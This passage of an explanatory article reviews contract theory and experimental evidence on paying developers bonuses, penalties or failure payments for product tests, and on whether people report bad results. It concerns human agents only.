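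With the 90% discount factor, the bonuses of 9.04, 9.6 and 10 correspond to penalties of 0.4, 0.6 and 10 after the first, second and third failures. An early success also spares the developer all the later penalties, so the first two penalties can be much smaller than the last, which has none after it.

Halac and colleagues compare the bonus form to contract farming, in which a company sells seed to a farmer and agrees to buy the crop, and the penalty form to book advances that authors must repay if they don't deliver. The two forms are equivalent only while the contract binds the developer. A developer that has received its 8 would rather quit than risk the penalty, whereas one that has paid its 2 would stay for a chance at the bonus. The principal should therefore use bonuses if the developer can quit.

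These bonuses also discourage a developer from delaying the report of a success. They rise over time, but too slowly to make waiting worthwhile. A bonus of 9.04 now is better than one of 9.6 next period, which is worth only 8.64 today.

With a liability floor of zero, Halac and colleagues find that the principal typically cuts testing short for both kinds of developer.

### When the developer has to produce after failing

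In *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026), the developer tests whether a product will be cheap to make and then makes it, whatever the results. Success means discovering that the cost is low. Developers are equally able but differ in their initial optimism, which only they know. The principal must pay at least the production cost it expects an honest developer to have.

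A developer that skips a test now saves effort and can also expect to be overpaid for production. Suppose production costs 4 if the project is good and 10 if it isn't, and the developer may run two tests with the success rates in the first example. After two failures, the principal puts the chance of a low cost at 20% and pays 8.8 for production. A developer that secretly skipped the second test still puts that chance at a third and expects production to cost only 8, so it gains 0.8 on top of the effort it saved. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the success bonus, paid on top of the production cost, from 6 to 10.8.

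If effort is the main problem, the best contract rewards only success, and a developer that fails is paid just its expected production cost. Khalil and colleagues show that this contract is best when tests are inaccurate enough, testing is expensive enough compared with the difference in production costs, and the pessimistic developer thinks a low cost is unlikely enough. The bonuses needed to motivate effort are then so large that neither kind of developer wants the other's contract.

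With accurate tests those bonuses are smaller, and optimists and pessimists may both be tempted to lie. An optimist can pose as a pessimist to get a higher payment for production. A pessimist can pose as an optimist and skip tests. The principal, believing that a long series of good tests has failed, will then expect production to be expensive and pay more for it.

The principal therefore has to pay the pessimist more for being honest without making the pessimist's contract attractive to optimists. Suppose a single test detects a low cost 90% of the time, and the optimist puts the chance of a low cost at 60% and the pessimist at 50%. The optimist then expects to succeed 54% of the time and the pessimist 45%. Raising the success bonus by 2.22 is worth 1 to the pessimist but 1.2 to an optimist posing as one. Paying 1 after failure, and raising the success bonus by 1 to preserve the incentive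 to work, is worth exactly 1 to both, because this "reward for failure" is in effect a fixed fee that comes with the pessimist's contract.

Khalil and colleagues prove that, for any given pessimist, the principal has to pay to deter both lies if tests are accurate enough and the optimist isn't too confident. The pessimist then earns a reward for success in any period and a smaller one if every test fails. The principal can wait until after the last test to pay the smaller reward. The optimist earns a reward only for success. If only one of the lies is a problem, the principal doesn't need to reward failure.

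These conditions are sufficient, so failure payments might also be best in other cases. But to justify them, a principal needs not only developers with private opinions but also accurate tests, work that continues after failure, and a reason to think that each kind of developer would otherwise pose as the other.

The number of tests changes as well. If tests are cheap, the pessimist runs too many, because repeated failure brings the two types' expected costs closer together, and an optimist then has less to gain by posing as a pessimist. In the example with the 90% test and production costs of 4 and 10, expected costs differ by 0.6 before any test, 0.24 after one failure and 0.03 after two. The optimist runs too few tests, which limits what a pessimist could gain by posing as an optimist and skipping tests.

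The principal could avoid the extra effort rent by hiring one party to test and another to produce. Khalil and colleagues find this best when private optimism matters little, and they give the example of drug companies that outsource clinical trials. When private optimism matters a lot, using one developer for both tasks can be cheaper, because the rent that keeps the developer honest can also pay for its effort. They suggest this is why the same surgeon runs the diagnostic tests and operates.

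### Findings that only the developer sees

In both models, the developer has its private information when it signs the contract. Li's scientist may instead obtain a promising finding at any point during the work. This finding proves that the project is good but isn't itself a success.

In Li's worked example, the project has a 75% chance of being good. A period of work costs 1 and has a 50% chance of success on a good project and a 10% chance on a bad one. On a good project, it also has a 10% chance of producing a finding. Someone who knows that the project is good will work for a bonus of 2. If everyone could see findings, the principal would pay 3.68 for a success in the first three periods with no earlier finding, and 2 for a success at any time after a finding.

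When findings are private, a scientist with an early finding would hide it and keep working for the bonus of 3.68. The principal does best to stop asking for reports and announce one sequence of bonuses in advance: 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods, and 2 in every period after that. After the third period, a scientist without a finding gives up because a bonus of 2 is too low for someone with doubts, while one with a finding continues until success. The principal can therefore tell who has a finding by seeing who keeps working.

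The bonuses start below 3.68 because the hope of a finding also motivates the scientist to work. A finding in the first period is worth 1.23 to the scientist, who can then work for the next two bonuses knowing that the project is good. A finding is worth 0.84 in the second period and nothing in the third, so the success bonus has to rise.

Asking for proof of a finding doesn't help the principal, since the scientist can still hide it. But Li's result depends on everyone seeing a success as soon as it happens. If the scientist could hide a success too, and didn't discount later payments, he would hold back an early one until the bonus reached 3.68. A constant bonus of about 3.56 would then be best in the example if the principal still wanted three periods of work from a scientist without a finding.

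### When the private finding is bad news

The problem is much easier if a finding proves that the project is bad and further work on a bad project isn't worth its cost. Suppose findings are common enough that each period without one raises confidence in the project. For example, a project might have a 50% chance of being good. Each period's work succeeds 30% of the time if the project is good and 10% if it is bad, and it reveals a bad project half the time. The principal can offer success bonuses of 5, then 4.51, then 4.14, which just cover the cost of each period's work. The scientist gains nothing by waiting, since skipping work doesn't make him more confident than he should be. He also gains nothing by hiding bad news, because a scientist who knows the project is bad needs a bonus of 10 to keep working. The principal therefore gets the efficient amount of work and pays no rent.

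If findings are rarer, a period without one can lower confidence, and the scientist is again tempted to wait. Li shows that the principal can still avoid paying any rent if the scientist can prove the bad news. Suppose success rates are 50% on a good project and 10% on a bad one, and work has a 20% chance of revealing a bad project. The principal pays 2 for a success and 4.44 for proof that the project is bad. The scientist then earns an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per period of work on a good project and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.44 ≈ 1 on a bad one. He breaks even on either, so his private confidence doesn't affect what he expects to earn.

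Here the payment for bad news is more than twice the payment for success. This doesn't reward idleness, because a scientist who does no work can't prove any bad news. In the earlier examples, a failed test shows only that nothing good happened, which would also be true if nobody had worked.

Getting a scientist to report bad news becomes expensive again if work on a bad project is still worthwhile. The principal then needs a large bonus to keep a discouraged scientist working, and an optimistic scientist may falsely report bad news to get it. Li finds that if there is no discounting and the absence of news is a good sign, the principal should offer everyone the large bonus when a success is valuable enough, and otherwise let work stop after bad news.

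### Why the answers differ

Manso is the exception because the developer must not only make an effort but also give up a method that is more likely to succeed today. A bonus for early success discourages this switch, while a payment for early failure encourages it.

In the other three models, the developer only has to be persuaded to keep working, and the main reward is for success. The principal never needs to pay extra for failure in Halac and colleagues' model, but sometimes does in Khalil and colleagues' model. In the first, the project ends after the last failure. In the second, the developer goes on to produce, so its private beliefs still affect what it must be paid. This matters more than whether the developer's ability or its optimism is hidden, since Halac and colleagues say their method would also handle private information about the project's quality. A liability floor also matters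 in Khalil and colleagues' model, because without one the principal could get the efficient result and keep all the gain.

Halac and colleagues offer a menu of contracts and Li doesn't because the private information arrives at different times in their models. Halac and colleagues' developer knows its ability before signing, so it can choose between contracts once. Li's scientist can pretend, period after period, that his finding hasn't arrived yet, and the extra pay needed to prevent this cancels everything the principal could gain from tailoring pay to his reports.

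### How a bad schedule shows

The timing of successes can reveal a mistake. The table gives the expected number of successes in the first example, for 100 projects.

| Payments | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a success at any time | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 4, then 6, then 10 for a success | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 6 for a success at any time | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 1 for every failed period, nothing for success, no deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

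In the second row, developers report success late because the bonuses rise too fast. They might be putting off the work, or might have succeeded early and not reported it. Dated laboratory records would help tell these apart, but the remedy for both is to raise the early bonuses or lower the later ones.

In the third row, developers stop early, after two failures, because a 10% chance of earning 6 doesn't cover the cost of a third test. Before raising the bonus, the principal should check how often these developers succeeded in the first two periods. If they succeeded more often than expected, they may be more able, and right to stop sooner.

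In the last row, developers report failures for as long as the principal pays for them. A deadline limits the loss, but getting the work done requires a success bonus. Long projects aren't always a bad sign, though. Under Li's posted bonuses, anyone still working after the third period should know that the project is good, and about half of those developers should succeed in each period. If far fewer succeed, the later bonus is probably high enough to keep developers working even when they have no finding.

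## What people did under bonuses, penalties and payments for failure

The contracts so far are based on the assumption that developers compare expected payments and ignore how the principal words them. Researchers have tested this assumption with students, online workers, teachers, factory staff and car dealers, but rarely with firms that run product tests. Most of the experiments test whether people do more work under a penalty than under a bonus that leaves them with the same money.

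### The same money in different words

In *Bonus versus Penalty*, Hannan, Hoffman and Moser (2005) asked MBA students to act as employees. One group had a $20 salary and a $10 bonus for meeting a production target. The other had a $30 salary and a $10 penalty for missing it. As with careful work on a risky test, more effort raised the chance of success but didn't guarantee it.

The students chose more effort under the penalty contract than under the bonus contract. The usual explanation is loss aversion: people mind losing $10 more than they enjoy gaining $10. The students also considered the bonus contract fairer, and those who thought their contract was fair chose more effort. The penalty's perceived unfairness therefore reduced effort, but loss aversion had the stronger effect. However, instead of doing actual work, the students picked an effort level in a simulated business decision,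 and higher levels cost them more money.

de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2016), in *Bonus versus Penalty*, tried the comparison on 853 online workers with a real task, which was to turn words into numbers for ten minutes. The contract paid either $0.50 plus $1.50 for reaching a target, or $2.00 minus $1.50 for missing it. When workers didn't know the target, they encoded an average of 41 words under the penalty and 40 under the bonus. When they knew it, they encoded 38 under the penalty and 39 under the bonus. Both differences could easily be chance.

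The null result for the hidden target is fairly convincing, because this part of the study had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, the average in earlier experiments of this kind. But pay may not have been the workers' main motive. When they knew the target, about 23% went past it although the extra words earned them nothing.

Researchers have run at least 26 experiments that randomly assign workers to equivalent bonus and penalty contracts. Output was higher under the penalty in 21 of them, but the size of the effect depends heavily on where the experiment took place:

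| Setting | Average effect of the penalty wording, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Laboratory-style task in the field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| All 26 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

Effects were also larger in small experiments than in big ones, as we would expect if researchers publish striking results and don't publish the rest. A standard correction for the missing studies reduces the overall effect to zero, with a range from −0.14 to 0.14. The details of the contract made little difference. The effect was 0.17 when workers had to reach a threshold, the closest case to a pass-or-fail test, and 0.15 when each unit of output counted. It was 0.24 when workers got the money in advance and 0.08 when they didn't, but that gap could also be chance.

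A larger laboratory experiment at Georgia State University produced a result in the same direction. In four-minute rounds, 268 students could count the ones in grids of zeros and ones or take paid breaks instead. Each student worked one round under each contract. Under the bonus contract, students received 25 cents per correct grid at the end. Under the penalty contract, they received $25 in cash at the start and gave back 25 cents for every grid short of 100. They completed 29.3 grids on average under the bonus and 30.2 under the penalty, a difference of 3%, or about 0.12 standard deviations.

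Nobody completed more than 50 grids, so every student had to return at least half of the $25, and a typical student returned about $17.50. People may not feel that an advance is theirs to lose if they know they will return most of it, so this experiment could understate the effect of a penalty that a careful worker can usually avoid.

### Who responds to a penalty

Nearly all of the gain in the Georgia State experiment came from the 22% of students who, after trying both contracts, chose the penalty version for a further round. These students had completed 3.5 more grids under the penalty than under the bonus, while the rest had completed only 0.2 more. But the students who chose the penalty were slower than the others to begin with, and the penalty only brought them up to the average. A principal that offers only penalty contracts therefore shouldn't expect to attract the best developers.

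Whether loss aversion explains who responds is less clear. De Quidt and colleagues measured it by asking workers which gambles they would accept, such as an even chance of winning $1.00 or losing $0.60. With the hidden target, workers who turned down more gambles encoded more words under the penalty, but not under the bonus. In *A critical evaluation of loss aversion as the determinate of effort*, Shields and Wilhelm (2024) had 160 people choose between 96 pairs of lotteries, then gave them a task adapted from the one Hannan and colleagues used. People again chose more effort under the penalty, but their measured loss aversion didn't predict how much.

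In that experiment, the whole effect came from the quarter of participants whose lottery choices best fitted prospect theory, which includes loss aversion. That quarter was only about 40 people, roughly 20 under each contract, and Shields and Wilhelm call their paper preliminary. Still, a principal that wanted to use penalties only on people who respond to them would not know whom to pick.

### Penalties at work

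Field experiments are closer to the principal's problem because people do their normal jobs, for longer and for more money. Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, worked with a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Some workers got a letter promising a bonus for each week they met a production target. Others got a letter saying they had provisionally been awarded the bonus and would lose it for each week they fell short. For teams, the second letter raised output by about 1% more than the first, which was a smaller effect than that of the bonus itself.

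Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, studied schoolteachers whose pay depended on their students' progress in mathematics. When teachers received the money first and risked losing it, their students' scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations. When teachers could only earn the money afterwards, scores rose by 0.051, which was not statistically significant. The gain from paying in advance came entirely from the first of the experiment's two waves, and there was no effect in the second.

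In a third case, the penalty seems to have backfired. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance. The manufacturer took back the advance bonus if the dealer missed its target. According to WashU Olin's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024), prepaying reduced unit sales by an estimated 5%, which cost more than $45 million in revenue over four months. The manufacturer had wanted to prepay every dealer, which would have cost more than $1 billion a year.

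Pierce and colleagues describe their estimates as somewhat imprecise, so the exact losses are uncertain. The researchers show that taking back a prepaid bonus can give car dealers more reason to game their targets. A developer that chooses its own tests has at least as much room to game its targets as a dealer does.

People game bonuses too. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) introduced pay for quantity in Chinese factories and hired inspectors to secretly check quality, which management didn't observe. Output rose and quality fell. This is the best field evidence here for the earlier warning about easy tests, since a developer paid for passes can also put less effort into whatever the principal doesn't see. However, the study concerns the quality of consumer goods, not how much people can learn from a test.

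Taken together, these results give the principal no reason to narrow the spread because it has worded the contract as a penalty.

### Whether people accept the contract

Wording may matter more when people decide whether to sign. In Luft (1994), people choosing between a flat fee and a performance-based contract wanted higher expected pay to accept the contract when it was worded as a penalty rather than a bonus. In the Georgia State experiment, 66% of students preferred the bonus, 22% preferred the penalty, and the rest had no preference. Brownback and Sadoff (2020), in *Improving College Instruction through Incentives*, found that college instructors also preferred the bonus, although they liked the penalty version more after working under it.

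In other experiments, penalty contracts were more popular. De Quidt (2018), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, offered each of 687 online workers a job under either a bonus or a penalty contract. The acceptance rate was 11 percentage points higher for the penalty contract. Imas, Sadoff and Samek (2017), in *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?*, asked people what they would pay for the chance to work for a T-shirt. The average was $2.54 if they would receive the shirt first and might lose it, and $1.76 if they would receive it only afterwards. Most of these people had probably never worked under a penalty contract, so some may have been curious about it. An average can also be higher for penalties even if most people prefer bonuses. But de Quidt's design is the closest to a developer's real choice, which is usually between one contract and no contract.

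Van der Stede, Wu and Wu (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Employee Responses to Bonuses and Penalties*, found that factory workers were more likely to quit after receiving a penalty. The study was not an experiment, so the penalized workers may have been more likely to leave anyway. According to IZA World of Labor, firms rarely use penalty contracts, which suggests that employers also see disadvantages in them.

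These experiments change only the wording of the contract. The penalty in the running example also lowers the base, which saves the principal 0.33 on average. If developers dislike the penalty enough to require another 0.33 to sign, the principal saves nothing. None of the experiments measures this dislike among firms, which may treat a penalty as an ordinary expense.

### Paying less for a better result

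Several contracts in earlier sections pay more for a worse result. Flannery and Roberts (2019), in *The Effect of Contract Structure and Intentions on Agent Effort*, tested how people respond to such a contract.

In the experiment, effort costs the agent 12. Three times in four, the outcome is medium if the agent makes the effort and low otherwise. The rest of the time, the outcome is high regardless of effort. The agent must say what they would do under each contract before learning which one applies.

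| Pay for a low, medium and high outcome | Average extra pay from effort | How agents responded |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 16, 20 | 12 | High effort most often |
| 2, 18, 14 | 12 | High effort less often than in the first row |
| 6, 14, 22 | 6 | High effort about a third of the time |
| 12, 12, 12 | 0 | No more effort than for no pay at all |

The first two contracts have the same expected pay, 17 with effort and 5 without, but the second pays less for the best outcome, and agents made the effort significantly less often under it. Under both contracts, an agent who cares only about average pay is indifferent between making the effort and not, so even a slight dislike of the second contract could change the agent's choice. A wider gap between expected pay with and without effort might well overcome that dislike. A principal that wants to pay more for failure than for success should therefore make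 the gap wider than the one that leaves the agent indifferent, and explain the reason for the payments.

In the last row, a flat fee that covered the cost of effort produced no more effort than no payment, as theory predicts. In the third row, about a third of agents worked hard under a generous contract that made hard work unprofitable, which shows some goodwill.

Participants playing the principal overestimated this goodwill. When agents could see how principals had ranked the contracts, principals ranked the generous contract higher and earned less, because agents barely reacted to the rankings. Principals would have done much better by relying on the choices they had made themselves when playing the agent in practice rounds.

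### Tolerating early failure

According to the theory of paying for a series of tests, payers should ignore or reward early failure when the developer has to give up a familiar method to try a new one. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested this with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. They began with a letter from the previous manager that described a decent strategy in the business district, but the best location was near the school, where the old recipe did badly.

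One group of players got a fixed wage, another got half of the profits from all 20 periods, and a third got half of the profits from only the last ten. By the end, about 80% of the third group had moved to the school, compared with 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group that shared in all the profits. Players whose early losses came out of their own pay mostly made small changes within the business district.

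Ederer and Manso also told some players that the game would end early if their profits in the first half were too low. This threat discouraged players from exploring, but less so when they would receive a payment, or "golden parachute", if their game ended early.

That payment is the closest this evidence comes to a failure payment that works. But under the main contract, early failure only went unpenalized and earned nothing. Players also couldn't save real money by being careless, so the game couldn't show whether paying for failure attracts people who never meant to try. A player who made mistakes lost a few dollars and half an hour, while a failed drug trial can put a small company out of business.

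Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biomedical researchers for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review and gives those it drops time to find other funding. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health fund a specific project for a shorter time and are hard to renew if the project disappoints. They compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 other scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

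After adjusting for differences in scientists' earlier records, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the programme increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. They estimated a 96% increase for papers in the top 1% by citations.

The institute chooses people it expects to do outstanding work, and its judges may see promise that a publication record doesn't show. If so, those scientists would have pulled ahead on ordinary grants too. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because the Howard Hughes investigators also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which looks more like risk-taking than pure talent. But the programme also gives more money and more freedom, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of its tolerance of failure, so a principal can't conclude that tolerance alone would double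 the number of breakthroughs.

### Whether people report bad results

The US reporting law mentioned at the start requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on the public registry within a year of completing the main measurements. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted 41% of them on time and 64% by the time of the audit. Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors that ran many trials did better than those that ran few.

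The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjusting for inflation, but the daily fine begins only if a sponsor still hasn't posted the results 30 days after a formal notice. The FDA sent its first such notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. A sponsor could therefore wait for a notice, which would probably never come, and avoid the daily fine by posting the results within 30 days if one did. The expected penalty dK in the earlier reporting condition is thus close to zero.

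Even a fine that was sure to be imposed might be too small. At $10,000 a day, it would come to $3.65 million over a full year, well below the $6 million that the developer in the earlier example expected to lose even with a failure payment of 2.

The audit doesn't fully fit that model, though. With almost no risk of a fine, a developer that cared only about money would post its successes and hide its failures, but nearly two thirds of trials had results on the registry. Sponsors may also care about their reputation, their other funding or obeying the law. The companies that could lose sales from a bad result had the better record, which suggests that many results are missing because sponsors lack staff or attention. The audit doesn't show how many of the missing results were bad. A failure payment would help with concealment, but if a university has nobody to fill in the forms, it would be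 cheaper to pay for that work.

Aviation relies more on leniency. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who see or make a mistake. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the regulator later finds out about it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or people found to have committed another violation in the previous five years. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and removes names before sharing them.

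The number of reports shows that people will report many mistakes if reporting is safe, but not how many they still leave unreported. There is no comparison group to show how many they would have reported without the protection. Pilots also gain the most from reporting when the regulator is likely to learn of the mistake anyway, so the system may work least well for errors that nobody else saw.

The bigger obstacle to copying it is keeping reports confidential. Reporting does a pilot almost no harm because neither employers nor passengers learn who wrote the report. A developer that reports a failed product test usually has to name the product, and immunity from a fine doesn't make up for the lost sales. Immunity might work for near misses and faults found during development, where the principal can learn from the report without publishing the product's name.

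Penalties can also lead people to report less honestly. Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2016), in *Cheating and Loss Aversion*, had students search tables for pairs of numbers that add up to ten. The students exaggerated their scores more when they stood to lose money they already had than when they stood to gain it, while the penalty had no clear effect on their actual performance. If a developer scores its own tests, this is a reason to word the contract as a bonus or to have somebody else do the scoring.

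### What nobody has tested

No study appears to have randomly offered some developers a payment for a failed product test and others a grant or a prize, then compared how many ran the test, how carefully they worked and whether they reported the result. Claims about which developers a failure payment attracts, and how many hopeless products it brings in, therefore rest on theory and assumed numbers.

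The penalties in the experiments were also small. The rare-failure contract charged 5.33 times the cost of the work for a failure, and the students at Georgia State risked only money the experimenters had just given them. The experiments don't show how a firm behaves when a single result could cost it several times what it spent on the test.

A trial with drug companies would be hard to run. In the earlier example with 100 firms, a failure payment of 5.7 raised the number that tested from 67 to 70. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a researcher would need about 3,800 firms with the payment and another 3,800 without it. Far fewer firms than that have a suitable drug for any one disease.

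Large software companies are in a better position because they run thousands of A/B tests a year. Such a company could randomly offer some teams only a launch bonus and others the same bonus plus a small payment for registered tests that fail, then compare how many tests each group ran and how many bad results it reported. The company could also rerun a sample of the failed tests to check whether the teams had been careful.
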